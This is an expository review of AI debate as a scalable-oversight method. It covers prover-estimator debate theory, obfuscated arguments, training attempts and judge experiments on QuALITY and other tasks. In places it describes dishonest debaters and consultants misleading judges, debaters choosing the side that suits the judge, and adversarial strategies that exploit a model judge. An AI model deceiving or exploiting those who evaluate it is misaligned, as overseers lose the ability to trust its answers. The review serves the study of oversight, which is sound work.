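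The same post describes a possible remedy, in which Bob multiplies two primes of his own, shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and asks whether a factor lies in a given range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes, so if the copy claims to know it too, he can expose it. This requires Bob to make up questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. He can do this for factoring, but not for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, where producing even one question with a known solution is hard. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, that proves little unless the made-up question is as hard as the real one, and the researchers had no general way to establish that.

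### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Bob, now the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true rather than having to find the false one. Alice, the prover, has to show where his estimates are wrong.

They compare this to code review. A reviewer often cannot find the bug in a large piece of code, but can judge where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the code passes enough of them, it probably works, although no single test proves that it does.

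A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His figure for one may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A random draw based on Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule determines whether the main claim then holds. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
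5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the main claim. At the last level there is no further split. The judge decides the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Alice also receives a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's verdict at the end counts most.

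To see how this protects an honest prover, suppose regulators approve a treatment if at least seven of ten trials favour it, and eight do. Alice answers yes. There is one level of splitting, and the stakes are 1/16 for the opening reward, 1/4 for the first round and 1 for the last. If Bob is honest, he gives her answer a probability of 100% and makes no errors later, so Alice receives 1/16.

Suppose Bob says 20% instead. Alice's expected opening reward falls to 0.0125, and she objects that his figure is too low. If Bob now gives accurate estimates for the ten trials, the draw always leads to approval, and Alice gains 1/4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2. He can avoid this by giving estimates that make approval only 20% likely, but then he must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points about some favourable trial. Alice picks that trial, the judge confirms that it favours the treatment, and she gains 1 ×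 (1 − 0.8) = 0.2. She ends with 0.2125 either way, so Bob loses more than three times as much by lying as he would have by being honest.

### Why obfuscation stops paying

Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob knows by other means that the main claim is false, as he would with the prime numbers, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He gives each subclaim 90% and makes his estimates depend on one another so that exactly one subclaim is false in every draw. The main claim therefore always fails, as he predicted, and Alice earns nothing from the first round.

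She then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her expected gain is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. In plain recursive debate, she would have won with the same argument nine times in ten.

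Each subclaim is either true or false, so Bob's probabilities aren't the correct answers, but they are computationally indistinguishable from them. This means that, on average over many questions, no test Alice has the computing power to run can distinguish true-or-false labels drawn from Bob's probabilities from the correct labels. She therefore can't find a pattern in Bob's errors, which is the only way she can earn a reward.

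Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such estimates exist for any strategy of Alice's, and that Bob needs only moderately more computation than she does. In the proof, Bob starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in his errors, he adjusts his estimates to remove it. Each adjustment brings his estimates closer to the truth, which limits how many he can make. The limit depends on δ, the advantage Alice is left with, and not on how hard the subclaims are.

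The bound on Bob's computation is still large. It grows in proportion to 2^(2q)/δ², because he has to represent every combination of answers to q subclaims. The factor 2^(2q) is about a million for ten subclaims and about a trillion for twenty, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

Nobody could run the procedure in the proof, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find it some other way. The strategy is also a response to one particular Alice, so the theorem describes a game in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Alice's best choice in this game is to answer nearly all questions correctly, provided that she has suitable arguments for the truth. For training, the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update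 to Alice.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If she planted the false subclaim herself and remembers where it is, she can pick a true one, say that 90% is too low, and collect 0.1 every time. A reader raised this case in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as copies of one model, and that it would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model. He suggested letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context.

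### Which honest arguments survive

If an estimator can win by being unsure, he might also beat an honest prover. The protocol therefore protects an honest prover only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability he implies for the main claim is within ρ times ε of the truth. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the main claim.

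The argument from ten trials meets this condition with ρ = 4. The total drops below seven only if at least two of the eight favourable trials fail. If Bob gives each of these eight a 95% chance, approval falls the most when they fail in four fixed pairs, with only one pair failing at a time. Each pair fails 5% of the time, so approval falls to 80%, and a five-point error on each trial becomes a 20-point error on the conclusion.

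A proof with ten necessary steps does much worse. Bob can give each step a 90% chance of being correct and suppose that exactly one is wrong, as he did with the obfuscated argument. He then gives a true theorem a probability of 0%, although he is off by only ten points on each step. Here ρ is 10, equal to the number of steps.

With two levels of splitting, Bob can spread the error over 100 small steps, at one point each. An honest Alice can then gain at most 0.01 in the final round. If the stakes are set for ρ = 4, she would have received 1/64, or about 0.016, from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying. Setting the stakes for ρ = 10 would restore his incentive to be honest but leave very little reward to learn from. After d levels, the difference in reward between honesty and lying is roughly 1/ρ^d. With five levels, this is about 1/1,000 for ρ = 4 and 1/100,000 for ρ = 10, which is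 no better than letting Bob guess in plain recursive debate.

The 2025 version of the paper had a stricter condition, that errors shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. Its main theorem was wrong, and the researchers corrected it in a 2026 revision, which measures stability by fractional block sensitivity, as Li and colleagues also do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice has no stable argument for the truth, her expected reward is low, and she still cannot do well by lying. A developer could tell from her average reward whether training had succeeded.

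The researchers' proposed method for making arguments stable weakens this reassurance. It backs every human judgement in the argument with many independent pieces of evidence and takes the majority. The method fails if the pieces share a flaw, and the argument then looks stable although its conclusion may be false. The protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent, and the researchers leave open how a human judge could establish this.

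Barnes, who with Christiano had first reported the problem, praised the mathematics but doubted that it should change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she wrote that the protocol does not solve her original examples. She argued that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was telling such arguments apart from honest ones that are just as long and fragile. She also objected that the condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. Her comment was about the 2025 condition, but it largely applies to the revised one too, under which such arguments remain possible in principle but do no better than guessing.

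Few dispute what the theorem says, but Brown-Cohen and Irving state that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought her recipe for obfuscation might not work for every claim. But she gave the counterexample of a model that has learned to translate without seeing paired texts. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly without having any compact argument that would convince a person.

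Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, suggested a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue over whether the proof uses another theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

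### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their work as the first attempt to train language models on this protocol. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate concerned the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and were then trained separately. Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle that decided whether the final subclaims were true.

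The estimator learned from these verdicts by minimising its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The prover learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The researchers rewarded it for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct final answers, and penalised it for moving away from the original model. Following the theory, they updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

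Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs had moved from those of the original model, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou concluded that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The larger models showed the same pattern. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

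An accuracy of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the subclaims were true. If 60% were, an estimator could score as well by calling every subclaim true. The paper also compares the trained pair only with an untrained one. It describes two other baselines, a single model answering directly and a plain recursive debate, but gives no results for either, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the estimator's probabilities helped or hurt.

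Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, caused by a mismatch between the game's incentives and how gradient-based training works, and not by the scale of their experiment. Their data are too thin to support this conclusion. With one update every five iterations, a run of 100 iterations updates the prover only 20 times, and the flat KL divergence shows that these updates barely changed it. The prover had therefore not converged, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of agents that converge to degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

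The limitations they list suggest simpler explanations. The models were small, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. The oracle's verdicts were noisy, and the training did not directly reward the prover for splitting a claim sensibly. The theory assumes that an honest prover can produce a valid split and answer every part of it. If a model cannot do that, its failure to learn is weak evidence about the incentives. Other researchers have successfully trained models with opposed rewards under simpler protocols, which also makes a general conflict between such games and gradient-based training less likely.

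The setup also differed from the proposed protocol. The oracle was far more capable than the debaters, so the experiment had no weak judge. The oracle also supplied truth values for training the estimator directly, whereas in the protocol the estimator (Bob) receives the opposite of the prover's (Alice's) reward, and the judge rules only on the last subclaim.

The experiment did not test obfuscation either. Obfuscation is worst in deep debate trees, but these trees were shallow, and the researchers neither planted hidden flaws nor measured whether the prover produced any. They acknowledge that training failed even when nobody was trying to obfuscate. They propose to first make the oracle's verdicts reliable, then check that subclaims follow from their parent claims, and train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would then train the models jointly, and test them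 on deep arguments with hidden flaws only once that training was stable.

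## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the text

Guan and Hou took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that researchers had used for several years to test simpler debates. In these experiments, the debaters read a story of about 5,000 words, usually old science fiction. The judge sees only a question about the story, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters write and quote, which creates an information gap.

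Each QuALITY question has four answers, and experimenters keep only the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting. They also choose hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. General knowledge rarely helps because the stories are fiction.

One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would feel the same. The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted a line saying that the masters only wish to question and examine the passengers.

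### Short debates that did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports one of a pair of experiments that found no benefit from debate. Paid writers argued for each answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three short quotations. The 194 judges, recruited online, could also look at the story for 90 seconds. They did best when they had the story and the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story.

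The two arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added a round of replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges now had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading the arguments and replies, and 74.8% when they had only the story and the quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

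Michael and colleagues suspected that the judges had paid little attention to the debaters because skimming the story was more informative. They also thought that a debate limited to one reply put too little pressure on a dishonest debater, who never had to defend a claim for long.

### Debates between people

In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge and let the judge decide when to stop. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer and could question the debaters. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra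 round, which encouraged judges to report their uncertainty honestly and finish quickly.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence 46% of the time, and the judge had stopped too early a third of the time.

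The ten-point advantage is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent even though the same people took part many times. The researchers also added consultancy four months after the debates began, when the participant group had changed somewhat. They ran partial checks for these problems, but the result is still modest evidence from a small group of skilled debaters.

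Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 argued in place of humans. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges know what to conclude when they catch a clumsy lie but remain unsure when they don't catch one.

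These sessions helped judges little, as measured by their scores. A judge who assigned each answer a 50% probability and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges averaged −1.16 in GPT-4's consultancies and −1.20 in its debates, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds. In debates between people, judges averaged −0.89.

### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the first clear advantage for debate between language models on these questions. Michael later told Quanta Magazine that they had made the models good enough at debating to start getting results.

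In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds. In each round they wrote their arguments at the same time, after reading the earlier rounds, and each could first reason in a private scratchpad. Debaters had up to 150 words per round and consultants 300, so the judge read the same amount under both protocols. The debaters put quotations between special tags, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, apart from capitalization and punctuation. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

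The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so it was weaker than the debaters only because it could not see the story. It judged every debate twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because model judges tend to favour the answer in one position. The 21 human judges were selected from 30 recruits for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with each other. In the main test they made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

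With debate, the model judge was right 76% of the time and the human judges 88%. Without help, the model scored 48% and the humans 60%. Consultancy brought the human judges to 78% but the model judge only to 54%. The model's score without help was about what guessing would give, which suggests that it did not recall the stories from its training data. The human score without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other human results.

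Human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished debate. They were also cautious about their verdicts. If a supervisor had kept only the verdicts on finished debates that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions would have remained, with 94% accuracy. Combining up to six human judgements per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

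In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran a small version of the experiment for about $60. He used the published code, 40 questions and GPT-4-Turbo in every role, without selecting for persuasive arguments. Debate again did well, with 82.5% accuracy. Fleming reports an average of 57.5% for consultancy, but his results were 97.5% with a correct consultant and 32.5% with an incorrect one, which average 65%.

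| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (other readers) |
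| Fleming | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 40% | 65% | 82.5% | 85% |

The judges in all these experiments started with no opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already had mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore extends beyond questions about unfamiliar stories, although the gain over the judges' initial opinions was much smaller than on QuALITY.

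### Selecting more persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues also asked whether more persuasive debaters would make the judge more or less accurate. On the same dataset, Radhakrishnan had begun to train debaters to win, but Khan and colleagues used best-of-N, which means generating N versions of each argument and keeping the one that scores highest. The scoring model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, did not see the story and received a prompt much like the judge's. It read each version next to a placeholder reply that merely asserted the opponent's answer was better. The score was the model's confidence in the debater's answer.

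The second method was critique and refinement. A critic that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised its argument. Debaters were more persuasive with this method than with a single draft, but best-of-N worked better. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains stopped at about 16 versions.

The researchers measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers. Twenty debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection, played four matches each on 291 questions. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

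The researchers calculated separate ratings for each debater when defending right answers and when defending wrong ones, because a debater equally good at both could have a high overall rating without helping the judge find the truth. When a model debates a copy of itself, judge accuracy is the win rate of the copy with the right answer, so it depends on the difference between these two ratings. If the ratings are equal, the judge is right half the time, however persuasive the model is. A difference of 200 points implies 76% accuracy.

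Models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and the difference was larger for models with higher overall ratings. On 400 new questions, judge accuracy in debates between copies of a model also rose with the model's rating. Accuracy rose in the same way when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, but GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout.

In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. As N increased, consultants with the wrong answer gained more persuasiveness than consultants with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings had already made the models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selection could improve their defense of wrong answers more. The same reasoning would predict that accuracy also falls in debate, but it rose, so the presence of an opponent probably explains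 the difference.

The rising accuracy in debate is weaker evidence about training because the choice of model affected the ratings more than the amount of selection did. Part of the trend therefore reflects stronger models arguing better rather than pressure to win. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, used fewer invented quotations than the other models. The model judge preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers had to limit length to keep debaters from raising their ratings by writing more.

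The result was also weaker when a different scoring model, the base version of GPT-4, selected the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately, and its accuracy rose less clearly with persuasiveness. Human judges were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than with the best one, but about equally accurate with those two, even though the two debaters' ratings were far apart. People and models therefore seem to find different arguments persuasive.

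Best-of-16 can only choose among arguments the model already writes fairly often, but reinforcement learning can make very rare arguments common if they exploit the judge. Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, raised a similar possibility in a forum discussion. He expected that human debaters who knew their judge was a language model would try many strange adversarial strategies, and said he would not be surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He would not count this heavily against debate, because the models of the time were much easier to attack this way than people.

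### What the quotations contribute

Elasky and colleagues suspect that debaters help mainly by showing the judge the decisive passage, and several of Khan and colleagues' own results support this. Khan's team ran debates in which the models could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer. The earlier judges who could skim the story had also done best with quotations alone.

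Longer exchanges did not help either. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell significantly after the second. Neither debater sees the other's arguments in the first round, so if debate worked mainly by letting each side expose errors in the other's reasoning, later rounds should have improved accuracy.

Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. In 74% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge could not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

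In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did better with debate even though debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than human consultants did (5.8%). The amount of quotation therefore does not explain debate's advantage. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and failed, so the judge needs less direct evidence.

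A simpler explanation is that the opponent finds the passages that the other side left out. In the alien-ship example, a consultant defending the wrong answer could quote the ship's concern for its passengers and omit the line about questioning and examining them. The opposed rewards are useful here because they give an opponent a reason to search for that line and quote it. Once the judge has read it, choosing the right answer takes little reasoning. The experiment does not show that the judge could follow a difficult argument or find the flaw in one.

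GPT-4-Turbo did better still as a judge when it could read the whole story, scoring 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the judge's scores without help (48%) and with the text. Giving the judge the text is the better solution for a short story, but debate would be more useful when there is too much for a supervisor to read, such as a large scientific literature. Michael and colleagues find it promising for such cases that their judges needed only a small share of each story, but neither team tested debates over that much material.

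Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the quotation checker, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not find out. They suggest that debates could instead use experimental data for physics and simulators for mathematics. They also point out that a stronger model may know things from its training that it cannot cite or easily verify.

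### Debaters that lie badly

The dishonest side in the model debates may also have been unusually weak. Developers had trained these models to give honest and helpful answers, and a model assigned a wrong answer would sometimes concede. Khan and colleagues found that rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt made it concede on an additional 3% of the questions. If the dishonest debater always conceded, judge accuracy would be 100%, but we would learn nothing about how judges do against a debater that is trying to deceive them.

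Khan and colleagues used QuALITY partly because the models conceded less often on it than on mathematics or general knowledge. A long story usually contains some passages that seem to support the tempting wrong answer, which gives the models something to argue from. Khan and colleagues still considered it unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

The debates between people partly address this concern, since those debaters had no such training. As consultants they misled judges 40% of the time, but judges were right in 84% of their debates. Michael and colleagues caution that the debaters might have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. The researchers could not settle this by reading the debates, because they would have had to invent better lies and guess whether a judge would believe them.

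Michael and colleagues collected their data between February and August 2023, and Khan and colleagues ran their trials with human judges between November 2023 and January 2024. More recent models may be better at both lying and judging, and these experiments cannot show which improvement would matter more.

### A consultant that chooses its answer

Part of debate's advantage comes from comparing it with consultants that must argue for an assigned answer. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting consultants choose their answer and training them to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for, such a consultant will learn to choose it, even though it isn't trained to be honest. Roger thought there was a 70% chance that open consultancy, trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

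Fleming's judge might have been more accurate with a consultant than in debate if the consultant had chosen its own answer. The judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 32.5% of the time when it argued for an incorrect one. If the consultant had chosen its own answer and been right 85% of the time, as GPT-4-Turbo was when it answered from the story, the judge would have been right about 88% of the time (0.85 × 97.5 + 0.15 × 32.5), compared with 82.5% in debate. This is a rough calculation from 40 questions, and it assumes that the consultant tries to choose the right answer and that its mistakes are no more convincing than other wrong answers.

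Roger also argued that open consultancy can cope better than debate with a judge whose reactions are hard to predict. In debate, random variation in how convincing the two arguments seem can change the verdict on any question. A consultant that cannot predict this variation does best over many questions by choosing the answer that is easier to defend on average.

One of the researchers behind the original consultancy experiments replied that the even split was meant for measurement. If the model is usually right, a judge can do well by accepting everything it says, which makes it harder to see what supervision adds. The researcher added that a model trained through debate would learn to choose its answer in the same way, so the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate. Roger agreed that ordinary consultancy was useful for testing whether a debate protocol works, but still wanted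 researchers to compare debate with the best alternative when asking how to use an untrusted expert.

Khan objected that an argument does not have a fixed degree of persuasiveness. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but a judge who saw both would have to compare them and choose. If false arguments are often as convincing as true ones when nobody opposes them, a dishonest consultant free to choose its answer could do more harm than one assigned a side at random. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable systems, and saw the point at which this happens as a question for experiments.

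### Trials without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate without hiding anything from the judge. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than the best single-model method. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they had the impression that the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively. They also tried GPT-4 as the debater with the weaker Claude 2 as the judge. On general-knowledge questions, Claude 2 did no better after reading the debates than alone.

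Ryan Greenblatt raised these negative results in the forum discussion and complained that the paper's abstract overstated what the experiments showed. Valentine agreed that QuALITY was a narrow test and promised to add caveats. The later abstract names the dataset and says the judges were otherwise as capable as the debaters.

Valentine did not see the failures as strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on these trials and had not trained any models. He thought a judge needed to be at least as capable as GPT-4. He also explained that debate is difficult when the judge and debaters are equally capable, because it mostly adds noise if the judge already does well alone, and the debaters usually lack the knowledge to help if the judge does badly.

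Valentine proposed a more relevant test, in which GPT-5, once available, would debate before a GPT-4 judge that could see everything the debaters saw. He said he would count it as evidence against debate if this failed to improve GPT-4's answers on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better.

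## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

Valentine's proposed test needs a debater that is clearly better than the judge at problems both can read in full. Kenton and colleagues ran experiments of this kind later in 2024. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued as either debater or consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B, a small open model that judged worst of the four.

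The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, including QuALITY, they hid an article from the judge, as in the earlier QuALITY experiments. In five others the judge saw the whole problem. These covered college-level exam questions (MMLU), questions chosen to tempt models into false answers (TruthfulQA), artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), very hard science questions (GPQA), and mathematics (GSM8KQA). The ninth task, MMMU, added images, which the judge could also see. For each question they kept the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random.

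Each debate lasted three rounds, and both sides wrote their speeches at the same time. For each speech, the debater model wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive one (best-of-4).

### What debate added to the judge's own answer

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, a result nobody had shown before outside QuALITY. It compared less favourably with direct answering. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all four judges did better when they read the article themselves.

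On the five text tasks in which the judge saw the whole problem, GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after a debate than alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate. On the task with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap between judge and debaters. They therefore give most weight to the results from the two judges of intermediate capability, which suggest that debate helps slightly or not at all. This reading is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it depends on one p-value that would not be significant after correcting for testing four judges.

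They also suggest that the judges' training put debate at a disadvantage. Developers tune chat models to answer questions and select them on question-answering benchmarks, but few models have been trained to decide who won an argument. Training a judge on that task might put debate ahead. This explanation fits the odd finding that telling judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered their accuracy or left it unchanged. The weaker judges may have followed their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning in the transcript.

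Most other changes to the procedure made little difference. The judge did no better when the debate ran for three rounds instead of one, when its prompt included six worked examples, or when the debaters chose each speech from four drafts instead of writing only one. The researchers called the results on rounds and drafts mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, because picking the best draft imitates training with less compute, and a trained opponent should need later rounds to expose errors in earlier ones.

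It also made no significant difference whether the debaters spoke at the same time or in turn. However, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper from Carro's group, reports that the second speaker had a significant advantage when debaters took turns. Experimenters can avoid this advantage by having both sides write at once, as Carro's group later did.

### When the model chooses its own answer

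In these experiments, the researchers assigned the sides. For open consultancy and open debate, Kenton and colleagues reused the sessions in which the assigned answer was also the model's own choice. That choice was correct for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions, and 71% of the questions with images.

In open consultancy, the judge tended to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because 84% of the choices were right, each percentage point of accuracy lost on right choices cancelled more than five points gained on wrong ones. Overall, verdicts were more accurate in open consultancy when an article was hidden. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, and weaker judges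 did better with consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues nevertheless prefer open debate for training, because they think a weak judge most needs to notice when the stronger model is wrong. Training on the verdicts of a judge who accepts everything would only reinforce what the model already believed. But their method couldn't test which side a model would choose if its reward depended on the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models given a description of the judge tended to prefer the side that suited the judge over the side they had previously believed. A debater trained to win might learn to do this more often.

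People who get help from a usually reliable model face a similar problem, since they could often do best by accepting whatever it answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. All of them could talk to a version of GPT-3.5, which scored 75% by itself. People who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those who also read its arguments for each of the two answers scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's own score. Comparing people with the model is useful because a person who adds nothing to the model's own answer is not supervising it. The arguments were single speeches without replies, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about longer debates.

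### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis across their text tasks with five debaters: the four models, plus Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing from four drafts. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings.

All five debaters were more persuasive with the right answer than with the wrong one. On tasks with a hidden article, debaters with higher Elo ratings also led to more accurate verdicts. On the other tasks, the debaters differed less in rating, and the judge's accuracy varied little with the debater. A judge who can read the whole problem depends less on the debaters' speeches, so better speeches help less. Drafting four versions raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

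*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of judges. It used thirteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a 2025 version of GPT-4o, and treated debate as a contest in which the judge wins by reaching the right verdict and the debaters win if it doesn't. It compared each model's Elo rating in each role with the model's general ability, measured roughly by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer.

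On three of four datasets, more capable models were better judges, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same regardless of capability. On the fourth, BoolQ, neither rating changed much with capability. Engels and colleagues find this promising, because general progress seems to help the judge without making the debaters better at misleading it.

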